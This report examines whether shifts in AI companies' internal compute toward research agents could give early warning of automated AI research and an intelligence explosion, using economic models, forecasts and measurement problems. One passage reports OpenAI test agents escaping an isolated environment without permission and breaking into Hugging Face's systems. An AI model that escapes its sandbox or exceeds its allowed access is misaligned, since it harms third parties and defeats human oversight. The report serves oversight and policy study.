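# Surges in internal AI compute use as a warning that automated AI research is accelerating

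## What internal compute is and why it might give early warning

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they increasingly use their existing systems to help build new ones. This work runs on large stocks of specialised chips. The public can see the products these chips run, but not the internal work, which includes models writing code for the company's own engineers, trial runs of new training methods and tests of unreleased systems. Some researchers in AI policy want companies to track this internal use and share at least some of the data. If AI systems took over much of the research, companies would start using their chips differently, and the change might be visible before any new product was released.

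Compute is the work that chips do, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chip-hours, or money. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output is useful. Training the largest models takes whole data centres months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

### What one chip can do

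A chip in a company's data centre may run a chatbot for paying customers in the afternoon. This is external inference, and outsiders can roughly estimate how much of it there is because it brings in revenue and has a published price.

An AI company may use a chip to serve customers in the afternoon and give it to its own staff at night, when customers are asleep. An engineer might then ask an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) to find out why a program keeps crashing. The chip does much the same arithmetic in both cases, but at night it is running a model for the company's own purposes. All running of models for those purposes is internal inference, and the part that goes to agents doing research and engineering is internal agent compute. Internal inference also includes a good deal of work that involves no agent researcher: test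 runs, generating training data, the practice attempts a model makes during training, and monitoring other models for unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the engineer now wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one. The chip might spend a week, alongside a few hundred others, training one small model with each method. The company compares the two models and then discards them. That week is experiment compute, which covers research runs other than the one that produces the released model. Once the company settles on a recipe, it commits the chip, with many thousands of others, to that final training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on this scale takes months of planning and dedicated reservations of hardware.

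A company that moves chips to its agents must either leave fewer for customers, experiments or the final run, or buy more. This is one reason to take such a shift more seriously than a press release about how useful the agents are.

When a final training run ends, the chips it used become free to run copies of the model. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so those chips can run a great many. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train a leading model of early 2025 could afterwards probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. A copy may do much less research than a person, though. If a model needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would match a few thousand experts. Still,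 a company could quickly put a new model to work on research using hardware it already had.

### How automated research could feed on itself

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues divide that work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing all of the work.

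The companies' own accounts place them somewhere in between. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. OpenAI's figures, reported in November in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), are uneven. Its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and did well on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. No one outside the companies has checked these figures. The research organisation RAND gave a more guarded summary in October. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and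 colleagues, 2026), no system that any company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The worry is about what happens if the remaining steps go too. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* has the simplest version: the first version of a model produces a second that is faster and more capable, the second produces a third, and the gains grow with each round. People call this recursive self-improvement, and a run of ever faster progress that results from it is an intelligence explosion. (Usage varies. Some companies speak of recursive self-improvement as soon as AI gives any help with the next model, others only when it works with full autonomy.)

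Forethought examined a narrow form of the loop in which the stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves. Software here means everything other than the hardware, including the model's design, the training method, the data and the surrounding tools. Suppose automated researchers find a way to run the same model on half the chips. The company can then run twice as many of them to look for the next saving. But the search gets harder, because people, and presumably machines, find the easy improvements first. Doublings of efficiency come faster and faster if each takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slow down if each takes more, even though the workforce keeps growing. Economic models of research can make this condition precise.

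Two bottlenecks could hold the loop back. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments to test new ideas, and training each new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson thought there were plausible ways around both, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need and shorten training runs. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened, but that no one could be confident either way.

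Opinion has moved since then, though not all in one direction. In lectures that appear in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a computer scientist on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said he expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models improve models had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. If he is right, a company could automate much of its work without progressing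 much faster. A warning system based on compute would look for automation in the hope of predicting acceleration, so its evidence would be weaker than evidence of acceleration itself.

### Why outsiders learn late

The public cannot measure a model until the company releases it or gives an outside tester access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised this problem in a letter to the prime minister, which it published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's summary, AISI wrote that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before public release, and that some of those models may never reach the market. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning what AI can do only after a considerable delay.

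A model that is never released is harder for outsiders to track. The company could still use it for its own research, but outsiders who rely on launches would not learn about it and would have no public score to compare with the previous model's.

The delay is longer than the gap between internal use and release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, immediately uses it for research and releases it in June. The June scores describe what the company had in January. Whatever the model contributed to research between January and June goes into its successor, which may come out at the end of the year. Detecting acceleration also takes at least three releases, because two give only a single rate of progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of hacking and security tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling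 every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, a revision AISI could make only once it had newer models to test.

Even a large change in pace might go largely unnoticed. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, compares this to a bystander watching one sports car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the people in the cars, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars.

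A company that shares thousands of chips among its teams needs to know who is using them, so it records each job as the job runs, whether or not a product ever follows. Chan and colleagues think the leading companies probably already track compute meticulously, to control costs and plan. Outsiders do not get these records. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does, the compute used for experiments that AI directs, or how much ideas generated by AI contribute to model improvements.

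Part of the advantage comes from looking inside the company, not from measuring compute. An assessor who could test unreleased models in January would also learn in January. But test scores only show that a model could do certain research tasks. Records of the chips that the company devotes to its agents might also show how far it relies on the model to do them.

### Where the proposal came from

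Proposals to watch for early signs predate those based on compute records. In March 2025 Forethought recommended that companies continuously measure their software progress and disclose the results to trusted third parties, because this might give advance warning of an explosion. It also recommended that companies test how well a model could automate AI research, both before training and before release, and record how much existing AI tools sped up their staff. Companies could then commit not to exceed a limit, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, without specified precautions.

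In this argument, compute was mainly something that regulators relied on too much. Most proposals for governing AI at the time worked through hardware, tracking chips and requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Eth and Davidson objected that fast progress in software would make such measures outdated, because a company could build far more capable systems on the same chips. The objection is sound against a threshold on the size of a training run, but weaker against a record of what the chips are doing, because in their own scenario a company with a fixed stock of chips changes how it uses them by turning them over to automated researchers.

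Their preferred signal, the pace of software progress, also has a weakness. It is the thing expected to accelerate, so measuring it can confirm an acceleration early but can hardly predict one. They warned that by the time companies noticed the change, it might be too late to start putting safeguards in place. A more useful signal would track a cause of the acceleration.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the automation of AI research more broadly and published the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, in January 2026. Two months later, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), turned the general call for monitoring into fourteen metrics. One is how a company distributes compute across its activities, because automation could shift compute towards internal inference. They suggested that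 companies track this distribution, that governments set up confidential reporting for it, and that independent groups estimate it from public sources in the meantime.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* If pacing became necessary, they would have the government define thresholds at which automated research poses severe risks, and give companies that cross one a reason to move resources out of the riskiest work. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, or how much automation would speed up capabilities. A threshold has to be based on something measurable, and compute is an obvious candidate.

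### The claim to be tested

To treat a surge in internal compute as a warning is to make three claims at once.

One reason internal compute might give early warning is that automation changes how a company uses it. Agents work by inference, so if they do more of the research they should use more of the chips, and if they also think up and launch experiments, experiment compute may rise as well. But automation could also reduce compute use. Forethought expected abundant AI labour to bring fewer bugs in experiments, better choices about which to run, and earlier stopping once the important result is in, all of which save compute.

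Early warning also depends on an observer being able to tell a surge in internal compute use from ordinary growth. AI companies are buying chips, gaining customers and training larger models at the same time, so almost any measure of their compute goes up. For this reason, Chan and colleagues propose comparing internal with external inference.

The last claim, that the change comes early enough to matter, goes further than the GovAI proposal. Chan and colleagues describe tests of a model's research ability as leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the thing they track, but they do not say this of compute distribution. They warn that many of their metrics lag, recording automation that has already happened. They also describe a case in which an alarm based on gradual change would fail. AI might take over nearly all research tasks while one activity that still depends on people,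 such as deciding the direction of the research, limits the overall pace. The metrics would show heavy automation, but progress would not speed up. When AI took over that last activity, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics barely moved.

How early a warning must come depends on who has to act on it. A company can move chips from one project to another within days if its managers want to. A government will need much longer if it must first agree on a threshold and then find out whether anyone has crossed it.

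## Working out what automated research should do to compute use

To recognise automation in a company's compute records, an observer has to know how it would change them. Automation might increase the share of chips used to run agents, and Chan and colleagues treat a shift towards internal inference as a possible sign of it. But agents that do research also need experiments to learn from, which run on the same chips. Whether the agents' share rises depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

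### Dividing a research budget

Suppose a company sets aside an amount of compute C for research. It spends X on experiments and I on internal agents, so X + I = C. Its human researchers supply an amount of labour H, and each unit of compute spent on agents yields e further units of labour. If agents get better at research, or cheaper to run, e goes up. Research output is

Y = [X^ρ + (H + eI)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

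The number ρ sets how far extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments, and vice versa. Economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can get by on few experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits progress. At σ = 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car on the road.

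The model is this report's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a company's records. The closest published work, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), covers only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the question of how to divide compute between agents and experiments to future research.

A company that wants the most research from its budget moves chips from experiments to agents until one more chip would add the same output in either use. A little more experiment compute adds output in proportion to X^(ρ−1), and a little more agent compute adds it in proportion to e(H + eI)^(ρ−1). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

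(H + eI)/X = e^σ

So as agents improve, the company wants more labour for each unit of experiment compute. Replacing X with C − I and solving for I gives the agents' share of the research budget:

I/C = (e^σ − H/C)/(e + e^σ)

If e^σ is below H/C, the share is zero, because the staff already supply so much labour that the company does better using every chip for experiments.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. It treats agents' labour and human labour as interchangeable, which overstates the agents' contribution if they cannot yet choose what to work on. It gives labour and experiments equal weight, and it assumes that agents never duplicate each other's work and that managers divide the budget well. It also keeps C fixed, though a company with much better agents might take chips from its customers or from a final training run. Finally, it assumes that better agents do not reduce the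 compute that experiments need, which matters more than it may seem.

### What happens to the share as agents improve

When H/C = 1, a company that spent its whole budget on experiments would have equal amounts of labour and experiment compute on the model's scale. At this ratio, the agents' share of the research budget is as follows.

| Labour per unit of agent compute (e) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
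|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 17% | 38% | 75% |
| 16 | 15% | 47% | 94% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% | 99% |

If labour and experiments are substitutes, the company moves nearly all its research chips to agents, which is the surge a warning system would look for. With σ = 0.5, the share of research chips running agents peaks at about 17%, when e is near 6, and then falls. It falls because the agents become so productive that a few chips supply all the labour the experiments can use, so the company does better if it uses the rest for experiments.

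Between e = 4 and e = 100, the agents' share of the chips halves, yet they go from supplying less labour than the human staff to supplying eight times as much. A falling share therefore does not show that automation has stopped. Output rises, but it can never reach double what the staff produced without agents, because even with unlimited labour the company can run only as many experiments as its compute budget allows.

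The agents' share can also change when the agents have not improved. With σ still at 0.5 and e at 4, the share rises from 17% to 25% if the company doubles its research chips without hiring. If it instead doubles its staff without buying chips, the share drops to zero.

The fall in the σ = 0.5 column depends on experiments needing as much compute as before. If better software increases the output of each chip-hour of experiments as fast as it increases agents' productivity, the agents' share follows the σ = 1 column whatever σ is, rising towards half without later falling. This case may be as realistic as the original one, since a more efficient training method helps with small trial runs as well as large ones.

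The share of research spending that goes to running agents can also indicate how much a company would gain by running more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that, when a company minimises its costs, the fraction of research spending that goes to an input equals the percentage by which research effort grows when the company uses 1% more of that input. A company that spends 8% of its research money on running agents is behaving as though 1% more agent compute would add 0.08% to its research. So a falling share could mean that agents already do a great deal and that running more of them would add little. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the fraction of R&D spending that goes to inference.

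### Whether labour can replace experiments

Only one study, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), has tried to estimate σ for AI companies directly. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over the decade while researchers did not, so a company that can easily replace people with compute should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff followed the ratio of wages to the price of compute, allowing each company its own baseline.

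They did this in two ways. The first counts research compute in raw operations and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, because a technique that works on a tiny model may fail on a huge one. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

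The estimates disagree because each operation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The biggest models grew so fast that the cost of one near-full-size run rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying raw operations, they were shifting money toward something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. If they were buying large experiments, they were spending more despite the rising cost because they could not do without them.

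This disagreement is a serious problem for a warning system. In the model, agents get 87% of the research budget if σ = 2.58, e = 4 and H/C = 1, but they get nothing if σ = 0, however good they become.

There is some reason to prefer the version with large experiments, because taking the size of the largest models into account changed the estimate enormously, and it should have made no difference if raw operations were the right measure. But that version also has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. Since they measured the number of large experiments as research compute divided by training compute, this fixed the number by assumption. They warned that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.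 The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as an explanation and as part of the quantity to be explained, so the version's very close fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is only weak evidence for it.

The fraction is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Some of the gap between the two estimates must come from different definitions, since a failed attempt at a large model could count as training in one and as an experiment in the other. Still, experiments use a third as much compute as training under one estimate and nine times as much under the other.

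Other parts of the data have similar problems. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from company accounts, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. They also had to guess which chips each company used in a given year. When they kept only the years from 2020, the raw-compute estimate fell to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89. They described these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but that is hard to accept for 0.89, because it is below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. In the model, 0.89 gives agents a share of 33% at e = 4, 39% at e = 16 and 37% at e = 100, a plateau that an observer could easily mistake for a halt.

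Even perfect data on these years would describe only human researchers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025 and treated all labour as equal in quality. Agents may differ from people in the ways that matter here, for example by thinking at length about every result while the next experiment runs.

There is a little evidence that this kind of thinking helps. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the experiment had finished. Across the four settings, the model got more out of its experiment compute as it used more inference. In the fourth, it often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in and listed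 the conditions under which it would abandon a run. So extra inference can help get more out of a budget of experiments, at least for one model on one set of tasks. This doesn't show that σ is above 1, because extra labour would be expected to help somewhat even if labour and experiment compute were complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They would like companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results, but they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper trial would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

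### The feedback condition and the experiment bottleneck

Uncertainty about σ also affects the debate on whether automated research could keep accelerating by itself. Forethought's condition for this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

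Eth and Davidson work through an example with a single automated researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, which takes two months. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third eighteen, they take 3 and 4.5 months. If the second needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start, which is impossible in a real system. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall towards zero as software nears physical limits, but they see no reason to expect those limits to lie close to human ability.

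Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year before progress slowed.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared the speed of past software improvements with the growth in research effort behind them. Their central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, and for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems it was 3.5. After allowing for improvements these measures miss, they settled on roughly 1 to 4.

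All these estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the extra experiments that the chips allowed. Each new scale of hardware may also have made some discoveries easy, and a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales. Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5 to 2 in response to this objection, and that range no longer clearly favours acceleration.

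Besides arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need, they replied that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, and that work on prompts and on the software that turns a model into an agent needs few large runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends heavily on σ. If labour and experiment compute are substitutes (σ > 1), the condition is Eth and Davidson's r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be larger, because only the part of research that depends on labour grows with the number of agents. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research, for example, r would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of experiments limits research effort, and acceleration could sustain itself only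 if discoveries got easier as they accumulated. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Their version with large experiments also weakens the reply that experiments will need less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company can run its trial with half as much, but it can also train a larger model with the original amount. If it trains the larger model and its experiments have to grow in proportion, it can run no more of them than before. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model the same size and improving efficiency at that size, which might be enough to multiply its automated researchers.

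Work published in 2026 has not settled whether the condition holds. Tadepalli divided the yearly growth in the efficiency of running models by the yearly growth in AI companies' staff and got 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, AI must also learn to do new research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. Both requirements held in 49% of simulations, a figure he says should not be read as the probability of an explosion. He deliberately left any shortage of experiment compute out of the model. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and rising, based on a rough calculation from AI engineers' reports of their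 own productivity.

A large and lasting move of chips from experiments to agents would therefore be informative on its own. In the simple model, it happens only if agents can replace experiments, which is also when a software-only explosion is most plausible. The absence of such a move would be less reassuring, because if better software reduced the compute needed for both experiments and agents, progress could speed up while the agents' share of compute levelled off below half.

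### One forecast for an automated company

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the most detailed public forecast of how an automated company would use its chips, which Dean expected to go mainly to experiments. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its research during 2027. By the end of that year, he expected the company to spend 5–10% of its compute on running its AI researchers, 35% on their experiments and about 20% on generating training data. The table shows how he expected it to reach those shares. The last column, calculated from his figures, corresponds to I/C in the model.

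| Period | Experiments | Running agents | Generating data | Agents as a share of agents plus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 2025 | 5% | 3% | 20% | 38% |
| 2026 | 6% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Early 2027 | 14% | 6% | 27% | 30% |
| Late 2027 | 35% | 6% | 22% | 15% |

The last column rises and then falls, like the σ = 0.5 column of the model. In the scenario, the fall comes as AI goes from speeding up research fourfold to two thousandfold. Dean kept the agents at 6% because any more would have left the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. The same reasoning is behind a σ below 1, so the forecast and the model share an assumption, and their agreement is not evidence for it.

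Dean expected the company's total compute to double during 2027, so a constant 6% share still takes the agents from the equivalent of 400,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about a million. An observer would see this large increase by tracking the number of chips, but not by tracking the percentage.

Data generation could hide changes in the percentages too, because it is also internal inference and a company's records might not separate it from the work of agents. In Dean's figures, the two together rise from 21% of compute in 2024 to 33% in early 2027, then fall to 28% by the end of 2027. Experiments rise from 4% to 35%, so an observer would learn more from this company's experiments than from its use of inference.

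Dean labelled this part of his forecast a best guess, and it depends on a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly. In *AI 2027*, the company also delays releasing its models while it uses them itself, which is partly why customers' share of compute falls from 33% to 13%. A company under pressure to earn revenue might not delay its releases. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many large models companies will train, classes Dean's split for the end of 2027 as an aggressive scenario and assumes that training will take 30% of compute rather than his 20%.

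The starting point is also in dispute. Dean puts the share of compute that went to training runs in 2024 at 40%, while the figure is 90% in a model by the research group Epoch AI. Public estimates that differ this much for a past year could not show outsiders whether a company had raised the share of its chips used for experiments from 4% to 35%.

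## Measuring how much compute internal AI agents use

A company with a complete record of every job on its chips still has to decide which jobs count as agents doing research and what unit to measure them in. OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices in the figures they published on their internal agents in September 2026, and outsiders cannot convert the two sets to a common scale.

### Which jobs to count

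Internal inference covers at least six kinds of work. A careless count could mistake most of them for research agents.

| Kind of internal inference | What the model does | How it gets mixed up with research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering agents | Writes code, launches experiments and reads results for researchers | This is the quantity to measure |
| Office agents | Drafts contracts, helps recruiters, answers support requests | Staff use the same tools and often the same models |
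| Test runs | Attempts set tasks so that the company can score it | Many of the tasks are programming or research tasks |
| Practice attempts | Tries tasks repeatedly during training, which reinforces whatever scored well | The model works as an agent, often on similar tasks |
| Data generation | Writes text, problems or solutions for training other models | Research agents may launch it or do the writing |
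| Safety monitoring | Reads other agents' actions and blocks or reports some of them | It grows along with the number of agents |

A company's total internal agent use overstates its use for AI research because it also includes office work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex, its coding agent, now produces 99.8% of the weekly output tokens generated inside OpenAI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

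Test runs are harder to separate from research work. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simple count of running agents would have included all of them, although they were taking a test and not working on OpenAI's research.

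Agents also launch experiments, which need a separate entry because an experiment may use far more compute than the agent that started it. If a company put both under "agents", the total would jump whenever it let agents launch bigger experiments, even if the agents themselves used no more compute than before.

Some jobs belong in two rows of the table. An agent that writes practice problems for a future model, for example, is both doing engineering and generating data. Consistency probably matters more than which row the company picks, because a warning depends on comparing one month with another.

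### Who started the agent, and for what

The quickest way to identify research agents is by who uses them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), which contains most of the company's figures, covers its research organisation and calls everyone there a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This method misses any research engineering done elsewhere in the company. OpenAI reported in June that over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, though much of that may have been unrelated to building models.

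A company can also sort its agents' work by type. OpenAI classified its researchers' agent tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI R&D into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs.

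Some of this use replaced work that never appeared in any compute record. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell. When a researcher asks an agent a question they would once have asked a colleague, the agents' compute use rises, but the research may go only a little faster.

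High-level planning still used a very small fraction of the tokens. This is limited evidence that people remain in charge, because choosing a direction takes few words. An agent could write a one-page plan that commits thousands of chips for a week but adds very little to the token count. To measure planning, a company would do better to record the compute that each decision commits.

The log should also record which person or agent launched each job. Suppose a researcher starts one agent, that agent starts eight others, and each of those starts two more. If the log attributes all 25 to the researcher, the company can't see that agents launched 24 of them. Recording this would show how far the company's use of agents has stopped depending on the size of its staff, which matters because research that speeds itself up needs a workforce that grows without hiring.

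To determine who directed the agents' work, a company would need to record how often and when people stepped in, as well as who launched the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents then designed every experiment over 800 cumulative hours. A log of who launched the agents would show that a person started the project, but not that the agents designed the experiments.

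### Choosing a unit

Even if every job is labelled correctly, the unit of measurement can be misleading. The table shows how five changes, made one at a time, affect each measure.

| Change | Operations | Chip-hours | Tokens | Money at customer prices | Agent running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model needs half the compute per token, and staff run twice as many agents | Same | Same | Double | Double | Double |
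| A new model needs twice the compute per token and sells at the old price | Double | Double | Same | Same | Same |
| The company halves its customer prices | Same | Same | Same | Half | Same |
| Agents spend half their time waiting for experiments, where before they never waited | Same | Same | Same | Same | Double |
| New chips each do twice the work | Same | Half | Same | Same | Same |

The average number of agents running at once changes in step with running time, so it has the same faults.

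Chip-hours are the most suitable measure for a warning, but they are hard to collect. A server usually processes many requests together, so one chip may be serving a customer and a researcher at the same time, and the company has to divide the chip's time between them. A team may also reserve chips that sit idle.

Compute on newer chips also has to be converted to a common unit. Dean's forecast for an automated company used equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, but the right conversion rate depends on the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates, partly from chip sales, that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic (a standard measure of chip speed) grew 2.6-fold. If a company's hardware improved at those rates, each unit of arithmetic capacity it gave to agents would do nearly 1.8 times as much work after a year, even if the agents'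 share of that capacity stayed constant.

Tokens are easier to count, but the amount of compute per token varies. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to its record of the task, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. It reads 2.55 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. Servers save the results of processing earlier text, so the chips do most of this work only once. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes this reuse as extremely high when models work as agents. A company that counts the repeats could report about 25 times as many tokens for this task as one that doesn't. Counting only the tokens a model writes, as OpenAI did in June, avoids this problem but leaves out the reading.

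Token counts also rise when models get cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had used models of constant ability from November to June, and compute per token had fallen in line with these costs. Then the 56-fold rise in tokens would mean about 16 times as much compute at the 9-fold rate and almost no increase at the 900-fold rate. But the researchers must have moved to more capable models, which may need more compute per token, so the true rise could lie outside this range, and the token figure alone isn't enough to narrow it down.

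Customer prices weight tokens more sensibly. A large model usually costs more per token than a small one, and companies often discount text the model has already processed. But prices include a profit margin and change with competition. Unreleased models, which an early warning most needs to cover, have no customer price, so someone has to assign one.

The number of agents running at once may be easy to misread. OpenAI said that about 70% of its researchers use four or more agents, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's concurrency data record each person's daily peak and include agents that other agents launched, so someone who runs four agents for ten minutes counts the same as someone who runs four all day.

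### OpenAI's figures

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, both at API prices. Fortune (2026) reported the $600 as "computing costs", but it is what a customer would pay for that inference, not what it costs OpenAI. If running the models cost OpenAI 40% of the API price, for example, the median researcher would be using more than $240 of compute a day.

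OpenAI said only that the median researcher used agents in modest amounts at the start of the year, but Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. If he is right, the median rose more than 40-fold in under five months. A median can exaggerate growth, though. If half the staff barely used agents in March and then took them up, the median bill would go from almost nothing to a large amount, even if the heaviest users had increased their use much less.

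The heaviest users probably account for most of the compute. At least 10% of researchers used $7,000 or more a day, and the next 40% used between $600 and $7,000, so the average was at least $940 per researcher a day. It could be several times that, because the percentiles don't show how much the top users used. A warning system needs the total, but OpenAI didn't report one for its agents, in dollars or in chips.

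OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* works out, 3.1 workdays is 24.8 agent-hours, so each researcher had on average about one agent running day and night. Running time at least tripled in about eleven weeks or less. This is a total for the whole organisation, so it avoids the problem with medians, but OpenAI says its data cover only most agent use because the tools change so quickly. If coverage improved over the summer, some of the measured growth would come from better counting.

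Dividing the average spending by the running time gives at least $38 per agent-hour at customer prices, if both figures cover the same people and days. Anthropic's safety project used roughly $18,000 of compute over its 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. The two rates are closer than one might expect, but they are far too imprecise to convert one company's hours into the other's compute, because the companies run different models and Anthropic did not say whether its figure included the experiments or only the agents.

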